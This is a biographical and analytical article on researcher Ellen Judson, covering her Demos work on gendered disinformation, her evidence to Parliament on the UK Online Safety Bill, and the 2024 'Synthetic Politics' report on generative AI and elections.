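# Ellen Judson: career and research on disinformation, online safety and AI in elections

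## Education, arrival at Demos and the study of gendered disinformation, to 2021

Ellen Judson is a British researcher on disinformation and technology policy. She rose from researcher to head of digital research at Demos, a cross-party think tank in London, then worked on digital threats at the campaign group Global Witness and later as an independent specialist. *Engendering Hate* (Judson, Atay and colleagues, 2020) proposed a definition of gendered disinformation that people who study the online abuse of women in politics still cite. Her early arguments about regulating platforms grew out of the same study.

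Judson has a master's degree in Legal and Political Theory from University College London, according to The Org's *Ellen Judson*, a profile on a site that collects staff charts and the only source for the degree. The profile also lists a period at Protection Approaches, a British charity that works against violence directed at people because of their group identity. Before joining Demos, she campaigned for the protection of civilians in conflict zones and did research and policy work on preventing mass atrocities, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Ellen Judson*, an author page from her Demos years. Neither biography names a first degree or dates the master's, the early jobs or her arrival at Demos. The first firm date is October 2020, when *Engendering Hate* was published with her as lead author. She was a senior researcher in this period, and Lawfare's *Ellen Judson*, a contributor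 page on the American law and security site, gives the same title.

Demos dates from 1993, according to Futurized's podcast profile *Elizabeth Seger*, and has no connection with the American organisation of the same name. Judson worked in its digital research and policy unit, the Centre for the Analysis of Social Media (CASM), which Jamie Bartlett, Carl Miller and Alex Krasodomski-Jones led before she did. CASM combined computer analysis of social media with ordinary policy research. Software gathered and sorted more posts than any team could read, people read the relevant ones, and the findings went into recommendations for governments and platforms. In *Warring Songs*, a 2019 Demos report on information operations, Krasodomski-Jones and others had argued that such operations need not use false claims, because emotive material can be enough. They described four strategies: changing what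 people see, degrading the spaces where they talk, winning sympathy for a cause, and keeping opponents out of the conversation, which was the subject of Judson's first big study.

### Defining gendered disinformation

Judson wrote *Engendering Hate* with Krasodomski-Jones, Asli Atay, Rose Lasko-Skinner and Josh Smith. The National Democratic Institute (NDI), an American organisation that supports democracy abroad, commissioned the study and helped to design its method. The funding came through a National Endowment for Democracy programme, according to NDI's launch announcement, *Engendering Hate* (2020). Demos called it the first major study of the threat in its own summary, *Engendering hate*. This is somewhat overstated, because NDI had published research a year earlier on online violence against politically active women in Kenya, Indonesia and Colombia. The study's attention to people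 aligned with a state was newer.

Judson and colleagues defined gendered disinformation as information activities (creating, sharing or spreading content) that attack or undermine people on the basis of their gender and weaponise gendered narratives for political, social or economic objectives. The definition does not require the content to be false. Researchers often divide bad information into disinformation, spread by people who know it is false; misinformation, spread by people who don't know it is false; and malinformation, which is harassment or abuse with a political purpose. The team thought attacks on women in politics were too mixed to sort this way. For example, one tweet can repeat a rumour its sender believes, insult the woman concerned and help a campaign to get her out of office.

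The definition is loose enough to cover every rude remark about a woman minister, so the paper treats gendered disinformation as a pattern. It excludes sincere individual opinions, including sexist ones, that nobody has weaponised or attached to a wider campaign. Without this limit, the paper argues, women in public life would be beyond legitimate criticism. It distinguishes disinformation from legitimate criticism by looking at the manner of a criticism, its intended and actual effect, any covert motive, and the wider narrative it feeds. It concedes that the line is not always easy to draw. Covert motive is hard to judge because a tweet seldom shows one.

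The definition's wording is also slightly ambiguous. The original lists its two halves with neither "and" nor "or" between them. A later explainer, the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *What is Gendered Disinformation?*, uses "or", which would mean that a single sexist attack could qualify. "And" is the better reading, because the authors insist on a pattern with a political purpose.

"State-aligned" is also a broad term, covering both people who belong to a state and people whose behaviour or interests merely match the state's. The authors chose it because outsiders can rarely prove that a government directed a campaign, and because informal supporters may shield a government from criticism without being ordered to. As a result, a finding of state alignment gives readers little information about who, if anyone, was in charge.

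### Twitter in Poland and the Philippines

The team chose Poland and the Philippines as trial countries, where it had local partners, could work in the language, and expected to find plenty of disinformation or abuse. The conservative nationalist Law and Justice party had governed Poland since 2015. Rodrigo Duterte, president of the Philippines from 2016, was known for a violent drug war and jokes about rape.

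For the analysis, experts in each country first named the people who shaped political talk online, most of them aligned with the state in some way. The team collected tweets from these "key users", the accounts they followed, and a random tenth of their followers. It kept only tweets with terms from a lexicon of political and gendered words, then narrowed these to tweets that mentioned a likely target. The local experts had built the lexicon, and the team refined it as new slang turned up. People then read the remaining tweets, decided which were gendered disinformation, and noted the themes. Finally, the team mapped who followed whom to see where the sharers sat in the network and whether the most active had ties to the state.

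The full methodology went into a separate appendix, and the main text counts people more often than tweets.

| | Poland | Philippines |
|---|---|---|
| Key users who shared gendered disinformation | 16 | 8 |
| Average followers of those key users | 64,901 | 17,229 |
| Friends and followers who shared it | 115 | 216 |
| Average followers of those friends and followers | 309 | 773 |
| Most affected cluster, as a share of all mapped users | 22% | 13% |
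| The same cluster, as a share of users who shared it | 37% | 61% |

The Philippine network came close to an echo chamber. Its most affected cluster, a tight group of bloggers, influencers and online communities who mostly supported Duterte, had nearly five times its proportionate share of the people spreading gendered disinformation. In Poland, users followed several key accounts at once, so the network map formed one fairly coherent circle, and gendered disinformation circulated at a low level through most of it. The most affected Polish cluster, made up of people in politics, academia and the media, had about 1.7 times its proportionate share of the people spreading it. Another, around prominent political accounts, had 29% of all users but only 17% of those spreading it. The paper therefore recommended watching small, dense networks more closely than famous accounts.

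Sixteen Philippine key users posted counterspeech, which the authors understood broadly as speech against violence toward women. Some of these users had also shared gendered disinformation.

These percentages cannot be generalised from the sample to either country. A sample built from experts' suggestions of influential people close to the government will contain many such people. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot say that state-aligned users share this material always, or even most often. They chose Twitter because it was the easiest platform to collect data from, although Twitter use in Poland was not high and Facebook matters a great deal in Philippine politics. They also collected only English tweets from the Philippines, which limited the data further. As a partial check, they followed the links in relevant tweets, which led to mainstream news, partisan sites and a pro-Duterte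 Facebook page.

The decisive step, judging which tweets counted, was manual. The main text gives no figure for how often two readers agreed. The authors say intention was hard to discern in tweets that only repeated an insult alongside a news story. They present the study as a snapshot, which seems right.

### The six rules

The authors drew six "rules" from their reading, each a recurring way of attacking women in public life. They could not tell how much users were following instructions and how much they were copying each other.

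The first rule is to convince others that women are devious. Polish users accused women politicians of treason and of loyalty to Russia or to communism. Philippine users called women journalists "presstitutes" and attached the hashtag #FakeVP to Leni Robredo, the vice-president. According to the paper, calling someone a liar is efficient because it discredits whatever she says next. The second rule is to denounce women as too stupid for public life. When a male politician called Robredo "boba", a word for a stupid woman, one influential account posted four tweets about the insult, which together drew 727 favourites and 139 retweets. The politician soon apologised.

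The third rule is to make women afraid to talk back by using their responses to abuse against them. Polish users called women cowards for blocking them, and others whom the women had already blocked joined in, citing the block as proof that the women were dishonest. When Maria Ressa, head of the Philippine news site Rappler, spoke of rape threats, users dismissed them as fake news.

The fourth rule is to praise women for being sexy but condemn them for being sexual. Many tweets about Senator Leila de Lima, a critic of Duterte, called her "saba queen" instead of using her name. The nickname referred to a word for banana and a witness's story about an alleged affair. Mocha Uson, a pop star and blogger who supported Duterte, got much the same abuse from people who disliked her politics.

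The fifth rule is to show that strong men will save women. Polish users demanded harsher sentences for rape in tweets that blamed refugees and migrants, and some Philippine users defended extrajudicial killings on similar grounds. The sixth rule is to demonise the values women hold. It is based mainly on the Polish data, in which users conflated feminism with the left and used *feministka* (feminist) as a term of abuse. The team found little discussion of feminism in the Philippine tweets, where the nearest equivalent was the use of "yellow", the colour of the opposition Liberal Party, as a slur.

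The team could not tell from tweets how such attacks affect the women who receive them, so it relied on surveys by others. In Amnesty International's polling, 76% of women who had experienced online abuse or harassment had changed how they used social media, and 32% had stopped posting certain opinions. These figures support the claim that abuse silences people, but they do not isolate the effect of state-aligned disinformation.

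### Fact-checking and automatic filters

Little of this can be fact-checked. Robredo could rebut a false story about a pregnancy, and did so in a series of Facebook videos that addressed the rumours one at a time, but no document can settle whether she is stupid or insufficiently patriotic. Judson and colleagues think the harm comes as much from the violence and prejudice of the messages as from any untruth, so they regard fact-checking as important but insufficient.

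The team objected to automatic detection because of problems they found when filtering their own data. Their search for gendered terms in the Philippine data returned abuse, but also posts by women and their allies repeating the abusive words to condemn them. The team counted 1,241 tweets of counterspeech there. A central system that deleted posts for containing the same terms would remove many of those tweets. It would also miss "saba queen", because the phrase doesn't name de Lima or look like an insult to an outsider. The team concluded that centralised automated systems would probably both censor legitimate speech and overlook disinformation. They recommended that, if platforms used such systems anyway, local experts should oversee them and the public should know how they work.

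The main text reports no trial of a classifier, so this is a reasoned prediction about the tools of 2020. Part of the prediction is weaker now because today's language models process context far better than a word list does. Another part holds up better, because someone still has to learn each campaign's private jokes as they appear.

The authors also did not want the work to fall on the women targeted. Blocking and reporting matter, but they leave each woman to deal with a systematic problem one comment at a time, and users punish women for blocking and reporting, as the third rule describes. The authors wanted platforms to design solutions with women who had been targeted, and to judge success more by whether women could take part than by how many posts were removed.

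### The Böll Foundation articles, 2021

Judson took the argument further in two pieces she wrote as sole author for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German foundation close to the Green party. The longer one, *Gendered disinformation* (July 2021), is a policy brief on Poland and the UK. For it she interviewed the Women's Equality Party leader Mandu Reid, the Polish lawyer Eliza Rutynowska and the BBC reporter Marianna Spring.

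Judson defines gendered disinformation more tightly here, as manipulated information that weaponises gendered stereotypes for political, economic or social ends. Manipulated information still need not be false, and she includes true information in a misleading frame, rumours that nobody can prove, and plain value judgements. She also treats gendered disinformation as a form of identity-based disinformation, alongside attacks on race, religion or disability, and cites Protection Approaches in her notes for an account of identity-based violence. She stresses physical danger more than in 2020, arguing that when campaigners cast women or LGBT+ people as threats to the nation, violence against them starts to look permissible. Her Polish example is the towns that declared themselves "LGBT-free zones".

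Judson acknowledges that the British evidence is thinner. She lists cases, including a fake BBC account that reported a false interview with a party leader about sexism. In a note, she also mentions a study of abuse against women politicians that found no gendered disinformation campaign against the Home Secretary, and she accepts that sophisticated, coordinated campaigns may be less common in the UK.

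Much of the brief is about detection. Other researchers had proposed identifying gendered disinformation by its falsity, malign intent and coordination. Judson accepts these as key indicators but says finding them in a single post is hard and sometimes impossible. Attackers post pictures of egg cartons to taunt women as "reproducers", or swap a character in a common insult so that a keyword filter misses it. Some write about protecting women from violence, in language very close to counterspeech.

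If nobody can see intent in a post, perhaps the definition should not depend on it. In *Gendered disinformation as violence*, Gehrke and Amit-Danhi (2025) compare the 2020 definition with several competing ones and propose treating gendered disinformation as violence, whether or not the sender meant harm. Researchers then don't have to guess at motives, but this approach no longer excludes sincere criticism, which can also do harm. Their own definition still includes the purpose of preventing women and gender minorities from further political participation, so it still depends partly on intent.

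Judson's other piece, from a month earlier, is *The Online Safety Bill* (2021), a commentary that Demos published before the Heinrich Böll Foundation did. It applies the idea to the draft UK law to regulate online platforms. Judson criticised the draft for not mentioning gendered disinformation and for treating safety as though it meant the same thing for everyone. Because most gendered disinformation is legal, she reasoned, only the duties on "legal but harmful" content could reach much of it. Those duties would bind only a few of the largest platforms, so extremists could regroup on smaller ones. The draft's protection for "democratically important" content might also protect abuse that passes as criticism of a politician.

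She thought parts of the draft were useful. It would allow a representative body to bring a "supercomplaint" to Ofcom, the communications regulator, when platforms systematically failed a particular group, and she thought women facing these campaigns would have a compelling case. She wanted the law to specify the gendered harms it covered and the limits of its protection for political speech. She also asked Parliament and Ofcom to consult the people affected, and asked Ofcom to make companies include gendered effects in their risk assessments.

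Judson saw no remedy in government legislation for Poland, because the disinformation served the ruling party. In January 2021 Poland had proposed a law to fine platforms for removing legal content. The July brief therefore divides the work among governments, platforms, the media and civil society. Its recommendations for platforms include testing how design choices affect gendered disinformation and letting users report many posts together. Judson also suggested using the EU's Rapid Alert System, which coordinates responses to disinformation across countries, to warn of new campaigns. Such a system is least useful where the government itself is the source, and she acknowledged that "we cannot rely simply on governments to bring about change".

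## Evidence to Parliament on the Online Safety Bill, 2021 to 2022

Judson commented on the draft Online Safety Bill in 2021, early in a long debate over the legislation. The government published a white paper on online harms in April 2019, followed by a consultation, a draft Bill in May 2021 and a full Bill in March 2022. According to the Media Reform Coalition (2022), the Bill would require social media platforms, search engines and other sites that host users' posts to protect children, tackle illegal activity and uphold their own terms and conditions. Ofcom would be able to fine a company up to 10% of its annual global turnover and block sites that did not comply.

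Much of the dispute concerned posts that are legal but may harm adults. Index on Censorship's *Way Forward report* (2022) argued that platforms would censor legal material, and that a free society should have no category of lawful but "harmful" speech for adults. Others argued that abuse restricts speech too. According to the UK Parliament transcript, Andy Burrows of the children's charity NSPCC told the Commons Petitions Committee in November 2021 that people who face abuse online often withdraw. Judson gave evidence later in the same session, which was the first of her three appearances before MPs in under seven months.

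According to her Heinrich Böll Foundation profile, she also led CASM's engagement with civil society on the proposals. She therefore did much of her work on the Bill with other campaigners, in joint briefings and letters.

### What Demos asked for

Judson prepared a response to the draft Bill with Krasodomski-Jones, Josh Smith, Ciaran Cummins and Akshaya Satheesh. Demos sent it in September 2021 to the parliamentary committee examining the draft. The team's main criticism was that the draft would in practice push companies to delete posts, although the government said it was regulating platforms' systems. They used "systems approach" to mean changing how a platform works before harm occurs, such as how quickly a new account can post or what the recommender system (the software that chooses which posts each user sees) promotes.

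They illustrated the difference with two versions of one event. In the first, someone sends a politician an abusive post during a televised debate. The platform takes 24 hours to remove it, and by then users have shared it thousands of times and copied its language. In the second, the platform prepares for the debate. It reviews the politicians' reports of abuse first, suspends users who have repeatedly abused them, and on the night stops strangers from tagging the politician in posts. The second version would probably prevent more abuse, but it would also restrict legitimate speech, because strangers with fair questions couldn't tag the politician either.

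The team accepted that the law would probably lead platforms to remove more content. They thought this was justified where the risk of harm was significant and the restrictions were transparent, predictable, consistent and effective. They rejected the charge that the Bill amounted to censorship. In return they wanted firmer safeguards. They wanted privacy and freedom of expression to be among the Bill's "online safety objectives", which Ofcom's codes of practice must serve. They also wanted Ofcom to audit platforms' risk assessments and algorithms instead of relying on companies' own reports, and to classify platforms by risk more than by size. The team opposed any measure incompatible with end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. They wanted to remove the Secretary of State's power to change a code of practice to fit government policy, because a government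 could use it to make platforms serve its own interests.

The team objected that the draft covered disinformation only when it harmed individuals. Gendered disinformation can harm women as a group without harming any one reader. They also gave the example of a viral hoax claiming that officials had postponed an election by a day, and said Ofcom would have no power to demand action over it. They wanted platforms to change the systems that spread harmful falsehoods. They did not want the law to treat every false statement as harmful, because a regulator or a company would then have to decide what was true.

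When the full Bill appeared, Demos published a position paper on it. The Analysis & Policy Observatory, an Australian policy library, lists the paper under Judson's name. Demos supported regulation in principle but said that "the outlook is not good". It thought the problems could still be fixed, and advised the government to learn from the EU's Digital Services Act, whose drafters had already dealt with many of them. The charity Carnegie UK was slightly more positive, finding the full Bill more clearly systems-based than the draft, though still some way short.

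### The Public Bill Committee, 24 May 2022

Judson, by then lead researcher at CASM, appeared with Kyle Taylor, founder of the campaign group Fair Vote UK, before the Public Bill Committee, which goes through a Bill line by line and can amend it. They spoke in the last half hour of the afternoon, and most of the questions were about exemptions (House of Commons, *Online Safety Bill (Second sitting)*, 2022). The Bill exempted recognised news publishers from its safety duties and required the largest platforms to take special account of journalistic content and "content of democratic importance".

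Alex Davies-Jones, a Labour MP, asked whether the exemptions could be limited so that extremists could not exploit them. Judson preferred to remove them all. She argued that if a platform's design increases the risk of harm, the platform should fix it, even if some news stories then reach fewer people. Failing that, she wanted a higher threshold for qualifying as a news publisher, because an extremist could meet the existing one by setting up a website with a complaints policy and an editorial code. She also mentioned a parliamentary committee's proposal to protect content in the public interest, which would depend less on who was speaking.

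This position was firmer than Demos's eight months earlier, when it supported the intention behind the protection for political speech and asked for clearer rules. Taylor, more bluntly than Judson, said the exemptions could make the internet less safe. He noted that the broadcaster Russia Today would have qualified as a news publisher until it lost its licence a few months before.

Chris Philp, the minister, objected that the clauses on journalism and democracy protected types of content and gave no special status to journalists or politicians. Judson accepted this reading of the text, but worried that companies would give politicians and journalists special treatment because that would be the easiest way to prove to Ofcom that they had complied. A member of the public discussing another country's politics might get no protection. Her prediction is plausible, since checking who posted something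 is much easier than judging its democratic importance.

Philp also pointed out that human rights case law gives the press stronger protection than other speakers. Judson replied that the people who would gain most from the journalism clause were those who could not meet the standards of responsible journalism. When he asked for specific changes, she urged the government not to make platforms keep a publisher's post online during an appeal, because the damage would be done before the appeal ended. Taylor suggested that publishers should at least have to meet an independent standards code.

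Kirsty Blackman of the Scottish National Party asked whether the Bill had the right balance between removing content and changing its prominence. Judson said the Bill focused too heavily on content. She wanted platforms to assess the risk of harm to users, which differs from the risk that users will see harmful content, because the same post may hurt one person badly and another hardly at all. She also wanted companies to disclose how they had tested new features and whom they had consulted. Labour's Barbara Keeley asked whether the Bill did enough to protect human rights. Judson said it did not, and that its privacy protections were weaker than those for free expression.

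Demos followed up in June with written evidence, *Evidence on the Online Safety Bill* (2022), which described a dilemma in the "legal but harmful" clauses. If platforms could set any terms, the harm might continue, but if the government expected them to remove or demote particular kinds of legal post, ministers would be deciding which legal speech people could use online. To avoid this, Demos proposed separating the risk assessments from categories of content altogether.

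The committee made few changes to the bill. Woods, Perrin and colleagues (2022) reviewed the committee's work in *What's next?* and reported that the government's strategy was to accept no opposition amendments and make only a handful of its own.

### The sub-committee on online harms, 7 June 2022

Two weeks later Judson appeared before a Commons sub-committee with Edina Harbinja, a law lecturer at Aston University, Izzy Wick of the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation, and William Perrin, a trustee of Carnegie UK who had helped create Ofcom while a civil servant. According to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2022), the chair, Julian Knight, asked her first whether the Bill would damage freedom of speech. She said it could as written, because it gave platforms a reason to remove too much, and automated systems already over-moderated posts by LGBT people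 and Black creators. But she did not think the existing internet was neutral, because companies already decided who could say what for commercial reasons.

The witnesses disagreed most about lawful but harmful content. Perrin thought regulating it was less novel than critics suggested, since regulators of advertising, broadcasting and film had restricted legal material for decades. He wanted the Bill to list the harms it covered. Harbinja rejected the comparison because those regulators deal with what companies produce, while the Bill dealt with what ordinary people say to each other. She said yes when the Conservative MP Damian Green asked whether anything harmful enough to regulate should simply be made illegal.

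Judson read the clauses as requiring platforms to enforce their own terms and conditions, whatever those were. She said even this would be an improvement, but it would do little about health misinformation or coordinated foreign interference, which depend on what platforms encourage and promote. She supported cutting off advertising income from harmful posts, showing them to fewer people, and adding "friction", meaning small obstacles to abuse. For example, a platform could stop someone from opening an account and immediately sending abuse to the England football team. She wanted to hold companies responsible for their decisions and the measurable results, rather than for what users post.

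Judson's approach avoids some arguments about which posts to delete, but Ofcom or a researcher would still need to define abuse to find out whether a new recommender system has reduced it. Misclassifying a post in a sample does less damage than wrongly deleting it, which is a good reason to prefer this approach.

Perrin and Demos also differed on how closely Ofcom should examine algorithms. Perrin said Ofcom did not need to see their inner workings and should judge companies by outcomes. The 2021 Demos submission had asked for Ofcom to have the power to examine how companies developed and tested their algorithms. In the session, Judson concentrated on outside audits and access to data. She said platforms' transparency reports counted harmful posts without showing how safe a service was, so it was unclear whether finding 500,000 of them meant a good day or a bad one.

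Rupa Huq, a Labour MP, asked whether women and girls needed specific measures. Judson repeated two points from her 2021 commentary, that much of the abuse is legal and that the exemptions could protect it. She added that duties about illegal content would make platforms act only after the abuse had appeared, and she wanted the Bill to cover misleading advertisements about abortion. Perrin had helped to write a code of practice on violence against women and girls for use under the Bill. Harbinja preferred the Bill to refer to people's membership of different groups rather than name women.

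Judson wanted the response to risks facing children to depend on the type of risk. She argued that a discussion of self-harm might support the adults taking part but be unsuitable for a child without help, so deleting it would be wrong. She also warned against blocking too much, recalling that YouTube's automatic systems had once classed LGBT videos as sexual and kept children from seeing them.

### Anonymity

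Labour's Clive Efford asked the panel how much safety depended on people being able to prove who they were. Judson said the Bill treated knowing more about users as the main route to safety, and privacy as a slightly awkward addition. In her view, anonymity protects people from harassment, fraud and doxing (publishing someone's private details), and lets vulnerable people look for information without identifying themselves. She acknowledged that the Bill's verification measures were meant to protect women, but she feared that verification would become an expectation and would then exclude the people least safe online, disproportionately women.

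Stephen Kinsella, who campaigns against anonymous abuse, had put the opposing case to the Petitions Committee in November 2021, on the panel before Judson's. Under his proposal, unverified accounts would keep all their functions, but any user could choose not to receive replies from them. He cited polling in which more than 80% of users wanted the option of verification and 73% would use such a filter. His proposal answers part of Judson's objection because nobody would have to verify. But if 73% of users did turn on the filter, they would not receive replies from unverified accounts, so her worry about exclusion would remain.

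They also disagreed about who would check identities. Kinsella thought independent firms could do it without passing the data to platforms. The Demos team had predicted in 2021 that companies such as Facebook and Google would quickly capture that market. None of the sub-committee's four witnesses wanted to ban anonymous accounts, and all four wrote to confirm this after Huq's last question led to a misunderstanding.

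### From the Bill to the Act

In July 2022 Judson, by then head of CASM, signed Cybersalon's *Letter to Culture Secretary* (2022), a coalition letter to Nadine Dorries. The letter described the Bill as "on the verge of being unworkable" and asked for many of the changes Demos had proposed, including an end to the exemptions and tighter limits on ministers' powers. In the same month, Judson's *Voting online* (2022) used online conversations around that May's local elections to examine how the Bill would affect political discussion.

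When the Bill reached the House of Lords, she and Taylor withdrew their support. The government had by then replaced the adult "legal but harmful" duties with tools that let users turn off some kinds of content. Judson had wanted duties on platform design rather than a focus on categories of content, and these tools left the work to users. They argued in PoliticsHome's *We can no longer support the Online Safety Bill* that companies could keep promoting and profiting from hate while some people chose not to look. They also thought the plans for children would put up barriers, and collect more personal data to do so, without making the platforms themselves safer. Jim Killock made a related complaint on Open Rights Group's *Digital Privacy* page in June 2026, that successive British child safety measures had delivered far less than people expected.

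The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023 and retained the protections for news publishers, journalism and democratic content. It also provided for Ofcom guidance on women and girls, which the domestic abuse charity Refuge considered weaker than a code of practice.

Judson's proposal on researchers' access to platform data had a more mixed result. The Bill only required Ofcom to write a report on such access. Judson told the sub-committee in June 2022 that there was no clear path from that report to any change, and Demos proposed that the report should lead to a code of practice. The July letter went further and asked for guaranteed access for verified independent researchers. The Act kept the requirement for a report and gave researchers no right to data. Ofcom published the report in July 2025. Shortly before, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 had allowed ministers to make regulations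 requiring platforms to share information with researchers. This power is closer to what Judson and many others had requested, but platforms have no such duty for Ofcom to enforce until ministers make the regulations.

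## Head of CASM and the report on generative AI, 2022 to 2024

Judson became head of CASM in June or July 2022. She was still lead researcher when she spoke to the Public Bill Committee on 24 May, and she signed the July letter to Nadine Dorries as head. Krasodomski-Jones, who had worked with her on *Engendering Hate*, was director of CASM and interim research director of Demos until June 2022, according to MIT Technology Review's speaker biography *Alex Krasodomski*, which shortens his surname.

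UK Parliament's *Demos*, a list of positions at the think tank, has separate entries for the head and the director of CASM but does not explain whether the jobs differed. Krasodomski-Jones was a director, and so was Elizabeth Seger, who took over the unit after Judson. Seger arrived in early 2024 from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, where she had studied how developers release large AI models. Futurized calls her director of CASM, while UCL Political Science calls her Demos's director of digital policy. At Demos she worked on the effect of AI on elections, which was also the subject of one of Judson's last reports there.

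### Personal data and the news

The Analysis & Policy Observatory also credits Judson with two Demos studies that had little to do with elections. The first, Demos and Schillings' *Accept All*, examined where people's personal data goes online and what happens when they try to get it back. It was commissioned by Schillings, a privacy law firm. The researchers followed volunteers as they used their rights under the GDPR, the data protection law, to see the data companies held about them and have it deleted. The team then discussed the problems with academics, lawyers, technologists, companies and civil society groups. According to the firm's own account, *Study tracking personal online data footprint leaves volunteers “scared” and “concerned”*, one volunteer found 2,242 companies using records of their activity outside Facebook to target them with advertising. Some volunteers found errors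 in the profiles companies had built of them, which matters because companies also use such data in decisions about mortgages and credit cards. For one volunteer, 65% of companies ignored the requests for access, but for another only 10% did, so the firm's headline of "up to 65%" is one person's result and doesn't show the usual rate. The team also concluded that cookie banners, which are meant to give people control, often nudge them towards the most permissive settings. Judson made a similar complaint about the Online Safety Bill.

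The second study, *Drivers of digital discord*, examined how journalism and social media together produce hostile argument online. The team set out four ideals of a healthy information environment, then used three case studies of posts from influential British and American news organisations to show how digital publishing undermines them. Their main concern was that misleading stories feed debates in which readers can no longer tell news from opinion. They proposed reforms to reduce online harms and rebuild relations between audiences, news producers and platforms. Because the cases were chosen to illustrate the problem, they can show how it happens but not how often. The study still supports Judson's objection to the Bill's exemption for news publishers, since a law that exempts them will miss some of the hostility if their own posts help to start it.

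### Truth, equality and non-violence

The next report, Demos' *Synthetic Politics* (2024), also started from ideals. It is a 38-page study of generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video) and the resulting synthetic content. Demos produced it with University College London (UCL). Judson's co-authors included Kiran Basavaraj and Hannah Perry, and APO's catalogue entries also list Jeffrey Howard and Sarah Fisher. Howard works at UCL and is associated with its Digital Speech Lab.

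Almost half the world was due to vote in 2024. Fake audio of politicians had already gone viral, and chatbots had given people wrong information about elections. The authors thought generative AI might also make political information more relevant and help more people take part. To decide which uses were dangerous, they asked how synthetic content could damage three values they thought a democracy depends on: truth, equality and non-violence. This let them count something as a harm even if it changed nobody's vote.

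Voters need some agreement about what has happened to judge the people who govern them. They may believe a fake, but they may also stop believing real evidence. In August 2024 Donald Trump said that a genuine photograph of the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated. Researchers had already warned of a "liar's dividend", in which public figures escape blame by calling real evidence of their misconduct synthetic. The Atlantic Council (2024) pointed out that Trump's claim was slightly different, because he was denying his opponent's popularity rather than defending himself. Neither tactic requires anyone to make a deepfake, only that people know such images are possible. Labels on synthetic content would not have helped in Trump's case, because the photograph was real.

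The equality risk is closest to Judson's earlier work. According to the Munich Security Conference, sexually explicit images and videos of women, made without their consent, account for an estimated 90% of all deepfakes, and people increasingly use them to push women out of politics. (The estimate is not specific to political deepfakes.) A candidate targeted by such a video may stop campaigning online, and other women who see what happened to her may decide not to stand. The harm is much the same even if viewers know the video is fake. *Engendering Hate* had made this argument about fact-checking, and it applies equally to labels saying "made with AI".

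Non-violence, in the report, means a commitment to settle disagreements through respectful engagement and voting, and to respect the result. A synthetic recording that spread in Slovakia two days before the parliamentary election of September 2023 shows what might threaten this commitment. In it, a party leader appeared to discuss rigging the vote. People who believed it had a reason to reject the result if his party won, and people who reject a result are more likely to think force is justified. The risk to non-violence is the most speculative of the three, because several things have to happen between such a recording and any violence.

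The three values overlap, and the Slovak recording damages truth as well. The overlap matters little if the aim is for policymakers to overlook nothing, but more when they have to choose between problems. Nearly every deceptive political fake damages at least one of the values, so a regulator cannot use them alone to decide whether to worry more about a viral recording of a party leader or a hundred sexual images of local councillors.

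### The two action plans

The report divided its recommendations by urgency. The first action plan, for the elections then approaching, aimed to reduce the production and spread of harmful synthetic content and to help users cope with what still reached them. Reducing production is mostly up to the companies that build generative tools, while platforms are mostly responsible for limiting spread.

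One of the report's proposals was to give people tools to label their own synthetic posts and flag other people's posts that they suspect are AI-generated. The report acknowledged that a general labelling rule would be difficult to enforce, because software was not very accurate at detecting AI-generated content, but argued that voluntary labels were still worth having. Probably only honest users will add them, so the labels help mainly with satire, campaign graphics and other things that people might misread by accident. Once labels become common, unlabelled fakes may also look more genuine.

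They asked UK policymakers to fund independent research into the amount, type and possible effects of synthetic content before the elections. This was arguably their most useful request, because platforms hold most of the relevant data and outside researchers still had no secure right to it.

The report also described a gap between regulators. Ofcom dealt with online content that was illegal or harmful to children, and other bodies oversaw equality law and elections, but none was responsible for protecting democracy online as a whole. Demos had raised a version of this problem in its 2021 response to the draft Bill. The EU was further ahead and had published draft guidelines on elections under its Digital Services Act.

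Later laws have filled only part of the gap. The fact-checking charity Full Fact says in its *Briefing on the Elections Bill* that the Online Safety Act did not address the harm that false information does to democracy. It adds that the foreign interference offence created by the National Security Act 2023 is hard to enforce and does not cover political deepfakes made in the UK. The Online Safety Act did, however, make it a crime to share sexual deepfakes without consent. British law therefore protects more against the risk to equality described in the report than against the risk to truth.

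The second action plan was for the longer term and dealt mostly with the benefits of generative AI. It called for public and private institutions to use the technology to strengthen the same three values, by bringing more people into democratic decisions and by improving the institutions that the public relies on for information. The idea has some merit. In UK Election Analysis' *The threat to democracy that wasn't?*, Liam McLoughlin notes that companies market AI tools partly as a way to produce campaign material faster and at lower cost. This helps an independent candidate with no budget more than a party that can already afford designers. It also helps forgers, which is why the first plan was needed as well.

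### The dispute over the threat to elections

Before Britain voted in July 2024, the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) found limited evidence that AI would directly affect the outcome, The Independent reported. It did find early signs of wider damage, such as deepfakes that confused people and AI-made material that incited hatred. It wanted Ofcom and the Electoral Commission to write guidelines and seek voluntary agreements on the use of AI in politics. *Synthetic Politics* takes a similar position and also treats confusion and hatred as harms in themselves.

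After the vote, the titles of academic analyses were fairly sceptical about AI's role in the election. McLoughlin's has a question mark, and Helen Margetts, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, called hers *The AI election that wasn't – yet*. CETaS counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the British campaign.

Simon and Altay made the fullest case against the alarm in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They concluded that the large effects people had predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered far more. They argued that changing many people's minds is difficult with any technology. A persuasive fake still has to reach voters who are open to it, and they already have more to read and watch than they have time for. AI also makes it cheaper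 to tailor political messages to individuals, but such messages have limited effects. People vote largely according to their circumstances, identities and existing loyalties, which a video is unlikely to change.

They also argued that AI receives too much attention, which distracts from structural threats to democracy, such as laws that keep people from voting and politicians who attack the integrity of elections. Trump's remark about the Harris crowd supports both sides. He used the existence of AI to deny a fact, which fits the concerns in *Synthetic Politics*, but he could have called the photograph staged and many of his supporters would have believed him.

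Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reached a similar conclusion. Their essay on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Elections* page examines 78 election deepfakes. They found no intent to deceive in half of them. Some campaigns, for example, had used AI openly to translate a speech. They thought people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI, by editing a video or reusing an old picture with a false caption. They therefore put more weight on why people want misinformation than on how cheaply others can supply it.

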